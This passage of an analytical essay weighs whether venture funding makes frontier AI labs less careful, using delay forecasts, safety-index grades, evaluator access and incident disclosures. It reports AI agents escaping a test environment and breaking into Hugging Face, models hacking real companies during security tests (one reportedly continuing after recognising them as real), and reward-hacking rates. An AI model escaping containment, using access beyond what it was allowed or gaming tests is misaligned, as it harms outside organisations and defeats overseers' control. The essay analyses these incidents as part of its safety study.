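The number is so small because pretraining is only one part of the work. Researchers can keep testing ideas on existing models and using those models to help with their research, so they still make much of the progress they would have made in those weeks. The next model may reach customers several weeks late, but the ones after it may hardly be delayed.

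Amodei's essay also included a rule that could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. He suggested that the law should make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that labs keep applying the waits as AI takes over more of the research:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
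|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence, and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Labs would meanwhile keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. None of these measures comes close to gaining the "extra year or two" that Amodei had argued for in September.

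These forecasts depend on guesses about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, and the AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But the estimate for the six-week delay would have to be ten times higher to reach even a month.

### Did investors tolerate caution?

Supporters of the labs can say that investors accepted every delay. Investors kept paying more for Anthropic while it withheld Mythos, and they bought its shares after reading about a postponed training run. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission, and the company has survived doing so.

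A less flattering explanation is that neither slowdown threatened the next year's revenue, so investors had little reason to sell. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its listing, so it had new products to sell while the training of a future one was on hold. It has paused the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve, but its business didn't visibly suffer. The August pause didn't affect OpenAI's products either.

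The second explanation fits the evidence better. When investors thought in September that a slowdown might reduce spending on computing, they sold shares in the companies that would lose from it. They seem to have been able to price in the effect of caution when they expected it to cost money. Mythos is the main exception, since Anthropic withheld a finished product from most customers for months, but it did so during the fastest growth in its history.

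The delays were also too short to show how investors would react to a long one. If a lab postpones dangerous capabilities by three days and its shares don't fall, we still don't know what would happen if it postponed them by a year.

### A test that would cost something

In a proper test, a lab that needed money would hold back a finished model that customers wanted and a rival was about to match. The delay would be long enough for the lab to fall behind. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter. If holding back a model stopped that growth for three months, the company would miss out on about $8 billion of revenue in that quarter alone, and some customers might never return.

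Outsiders would also need to check the dates. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, so the public has only the company's word that the schedule changed. A false statement in the S-1 would carry legal risk, which makes an invented delay unlikely. An outside evaluator who saw the schedule in advance could verify whether it changed.

Investors might respond to a delay by selling their shares or refusing new funding, which would show that they punish caution. The punishment would have worked only if the lab then shortened the delay. At Anthropic, the founders' votes protect them from the shareholders, so no one could force a release even if the share price fell a long way. Its leaders would still see the value of their employees' shares collapse and rivals offer those employees jobs, though nothing in 2026 put them in that position.

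### Would Anthropic slow down further on its own?

Anthropic would probably slow down without its rivals, but not by much. In June it offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. By November it had dropped that condition for its six-week delay. But six weeks is less than a quarter of the shortest waiting period it wants the law to impose on everyone. The gap is a rough measure of how much longer Anthropic thinks it can wait when its rivals have to wait too.

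Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Otherwise, his reasoning implies a limit on how long Anthropic can delay, because its whole strategy depends on being at the frontier. If American labs are a few months apart, a company that delays for longer than its lead loses that position.

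In July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow down all the frontier labs at once. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Rodriguez writes that each week a lab waits, it risks losing customers, investors and its best researchers to rivals. In 2026, investors were not the first of these groups to leave.

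## Labs with and without venture money compared

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised venture money, do slightly better on most public measures of safety than Google DeepMind and Meta, which fund their AI mostly from advertising profits. If venture investors made labs hasty, we would expect Google DeepMind and Meta to do better.

### The AI Safety Index

The fullest comparison is the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 headings in six areas, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each heading. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas, on a scale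 from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

No company scored higher than a C+. The table gives the grades of six labs, along with three other measures as of early December 2026. It also includes Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which the institute did not grade.

| Lab | Main source of money | Grade | Published safety framework | Access for outside evaluators | Models held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Venture firms, strategic investors, now the stock market | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Employee-level, for six people | Mythos |
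| OpenAI | Strategic investors, venture firms | C (2.28) | Yes | Agreements with four assessors | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | C (2.01) | Yes | Tests before release | None known |
| Meta | Its own profits | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Tests before release | None known |
| xAI | Venture firms, then SpaceX | F (0.65) | Yes | None described for the graded model | None known |
| DeepSeek | A Chinese hedge fund | F (0.47) | No | None known | None known |
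| SSI | Venture firms | Not graded | None known | None known | Plans no early products |

Labs that raised venture money are at both ends of the ranking, with Anthropic in first place and xAI receiving a failing grade. Google DeepMind was only 0.27 points behind OpenAI.

A lab can have a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, without being strict. The Index's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Two of the four, Google DeepMind and Meta, had no venture investors, but all four compete with one another, so rivalry explains these changes better than venture funding does.

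### What the grades measure

The grades depend on openness as well as safety. The institute relied mainly on public information and could not check what companies told it. The four companies that did not return its questionnaire took the bottom four places, and returning it was one of the 37 headings. Another heading was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe, which reflects the company's politics more than its safety practices.

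A company also earns marks for legal arrangements that put safety ahead of profit, so Anthropic gains from having its Long-Term Benefit Trust even if the trust has never changed a decision. But this accounts for little of Anthropic's lead. Based on the letter grades, its lead over Google DeepMind narrows from about 0.6 points to about 0.5 when the governance area is left out.

The institute has possible biases in both directions. The Future of Life Institute (2026) said in a summary of the results that it wanted to counterbalance competitive pressures that may reward profits over safety, so it had no obvious reason to favor companies seeking investors. But one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round. Outside experts set the grades, which limits the effect of either bias.

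xAI's grade fell from a D to an F between December 2025 and July 2026. SpaceX took over the lab in that period, which makes this look like a test of what happens when a lab changes its source of money. It's a poor test. The experts were grading Grok 4.1, a model from before the takeover. xAI had also stopped answering the questionnaire, and the institute had added headings on safety incidents and military work. OpenAI's grade fell in the same period without a change of owner.

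Meta's grade rose from a D to a D+ while its source of money stayed the same. The experts noticed that the company began taking the risks of advanced AI more seriously after its leadership changed, which is a small sign that leadership can matter independently of funding.

### Access for outside evaluators

When the institute collected its evidence, the labs with wealthy parent companies compared well on outside testing. Google DeepMind gave testers up to three weeks with its model and turned off the relevant safety filters for them. Meta provided a version trained only to be helpful, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and its testers finished before its staff used the model widely. OpenAI used a wider range of testers than Google did, but they finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely. Anthropic named only one outside body that had tested its model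 before release, the British government's AI Security Institute.

Tests of a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development. The point about timing is sound, though Apollo has an interest in making it, since it tests models for deception and wants to work inside the labs.

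By the autumn, Anthropic had gone further than its rivals. It gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but the company may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may then say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

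OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI had also dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

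Evaluators can have financial conflicts of interest too. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator that depends on a lab for business has a reason to judge it leniently, whoever owns the lab.

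Google, Meta and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing a White House accord on independent evaluation. A White House body has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If all the developers comply, having an outside auditor will no longer distinguish one lab from another.

### Models held back and tests of behaviour

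The clearest cases of labs holding back models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra and also decided not to resume training one model after it got out of a secure test environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot, as Hindustan Times reports.

Some of the delays were involuntary. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the US government's request, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier made Anthropic restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities.

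Whether a lab holds back a model also depends on whether it has one dangerous enough to hold back. Google has no known comparable case, which could mean that it took less care, that its models seemed less dangerous, or that it delayed something without telling anyone. SSI is a special case because its investors accepted from the start that it would release no early products.

Tests of model behavior depend less on what companies disclose. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, recently launched a public tracker of such tests, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

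OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates of reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's models did best on prompt injection, with attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeding in 2.3% of cases, and Anthropic's models were close behind.

The reward hacking gap probably exaggerates the difference between the companies, because it compares a model from Google's faster, cheaper Flash line with OpenAI's flagship, Astra. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, has also chaired the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

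### One mistake, four labs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google learned that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. All four had used Irregular, a startup that measures how well models can hack. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Irregular built its tests around a fictional company but accidentally gave it a name that matched a real internet domain. Some test environments were also connected to the internet by mistake, and the models then treated real systems as part of the exercise.

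Irregular informed the labs in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. They told the public at different times:

| Lab | Public disclosure | What came before it | The company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Its own review of 141,006 test runs | Models entered three organisations' systems but showed no sign of pursuing goals of their own |
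| OpenAI | 4 August | Anthropic's disclosure | Models exploited a basic weakness in a real website |
| Meta | 5 August | A press report that day | Irregular had set up the test wrongly; Meta would publish a full account |
| Google | 18 September | Questions from the Wall Street Journal | A model entered three companies' systems and stopped; this was not misalignment |

*Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports the first three companies' statements. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had made no announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended and none was needed. It made sure the three hacked companies knew.

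The two labs with venture investors were therefore quicker to tell the public. They may be more open, but they also had more reason to speak. OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and journalists were already asking what else had happened. Google had less to explain until a newspaper found out.

Google's model seems to have behaved better than Anthropic's in one respect. Google said that Gemini stopped once it had identified the systems as belonging to real companies, whereas Claude continued after identifying them as such, according to ETV Bharat. But the models didn't all face the same situation, and the companies haven't published enough to show how often each model went wrong.

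One contractor's errors led to all four incidents, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. They do show that a lab with a rich parent, like one with venture investors, can make the mistake of trusting a contractor's test environment without checking that it is closed. The contractor, Irregular, is also venture-backed and raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia and Redpoint, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Sequoia also has shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, but nothing connects the investors to the errors.

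The Hugging Face break-in was different because OpenAI's agents escaped on their own through an unknown software flaw. Hindustan Times reported that Reuters had counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI that came to light within two months. Critics of venture capital can fairly cite that number, but the cause may be something particular to OpenAI, since Anthropic has the same kinds of investors and has disclosed far fewer incidents. The count also depends on how many agents a lab runs and how hard outsiders look for incidents.

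### Why the comparison is weak

Labs with venture money also raise money from large companies. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied most of the money in OpenAI's largest round, and Google owns a large part of Anthropic. Google and Meta also have shareholders of their own, who want profits as much as venture funds do. Comparing the labs can therefore show at best what difference venture investors make, and is little help in judging the effect of investors in general.

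Founders also choose their funders. Anthropic's founders already worried about dangerous AI when they accepted money from people who shared that worry. If Anthropic is careful, its founders may be the reason for both its conduct and its early choice of investors. Separating the investors' influence from the founders' would require assigning investors to labs at random, and no founder would agree to that.

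The labs also make different products under different laws. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so it can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. The French lab Mistral, which also publishes its models this way and came last in the Index, objected that the institute's method did not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Chinese companies also tend to follow government rules and draft standards, while American companies publish their own promises. The institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese regulation to make the grading fairer, but they still had less to read about DeepSeek.

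Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed a lack of regulation for the labs' poor grades in the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). If he is right, a venture-backed lab's low grade may have nothing to do with its investors, since labs without venture money operate under the same weak rules.

The most serious problem is that venture money at one lab can push another to release products sooner, even if the second lab has no venture investors to satisfy. Google, which had none, kept its chatbots from the general public until November 2022, when OpenAI, a competitor funded by outside investors, released ChatGPT. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public less than four months later.

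Suppose two labs would each test a new model for 12 weeks if neither had venture investors. Investors then push one lab to cut its testing to six weeks, and the other, which has no venture money, cuts its own to seven so as not to lose customers. Venture money would have removed 11 weeks of testing across the two labs, but someone comparing them would find a difference of only one week and conclude that the money hardly matters.

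### How much the source of money could explain

For the five American labs in the Index, the answer depends almost entirely on how we classify xAI:

| xAI counts as | Average with venture money | Average with a parent's money | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed | 1.86 | 1.67 | 2% |
| Parent-funded, through SpaceX | 2.47 | 1.33 | 61% |
| Neither (left out) | 2.47 | 1.67 | 68% |

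The last column is the share of the variation in the labs' scores that the groups account for. It is a fraction whose denominator is the sum of the squared differences between each lab's score and the average of all the labs. The numerator is the same sum with each lab's score replaced by the average of its group.

The labs with venture money have the higher average in all three rows, the opposite of what critics would predict, but this result depends on which labs we include and how we classify them. If we count xAI as venture-backed and add Mistral, which also raised venture money, the venture-backed average drops to 1.48, below the parent-funded labs' 1.67. If we then add the Chinese company Alibaba to the parent-funded group, that group's average falls to 1.40, and the venture-backed labs are ahead again.

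Even the 61% could easily be due to chance. Two labs picked at random from the five American ones would be the two highest scorers one time in ten.

The source of money could therefore explain more than half of the difference in the American labs' grades or almost none of it. Either way, these grades don't show that venture-backed labs are less careful than their American rivals, and they can't show whether venture money has made all the American labs less careful.
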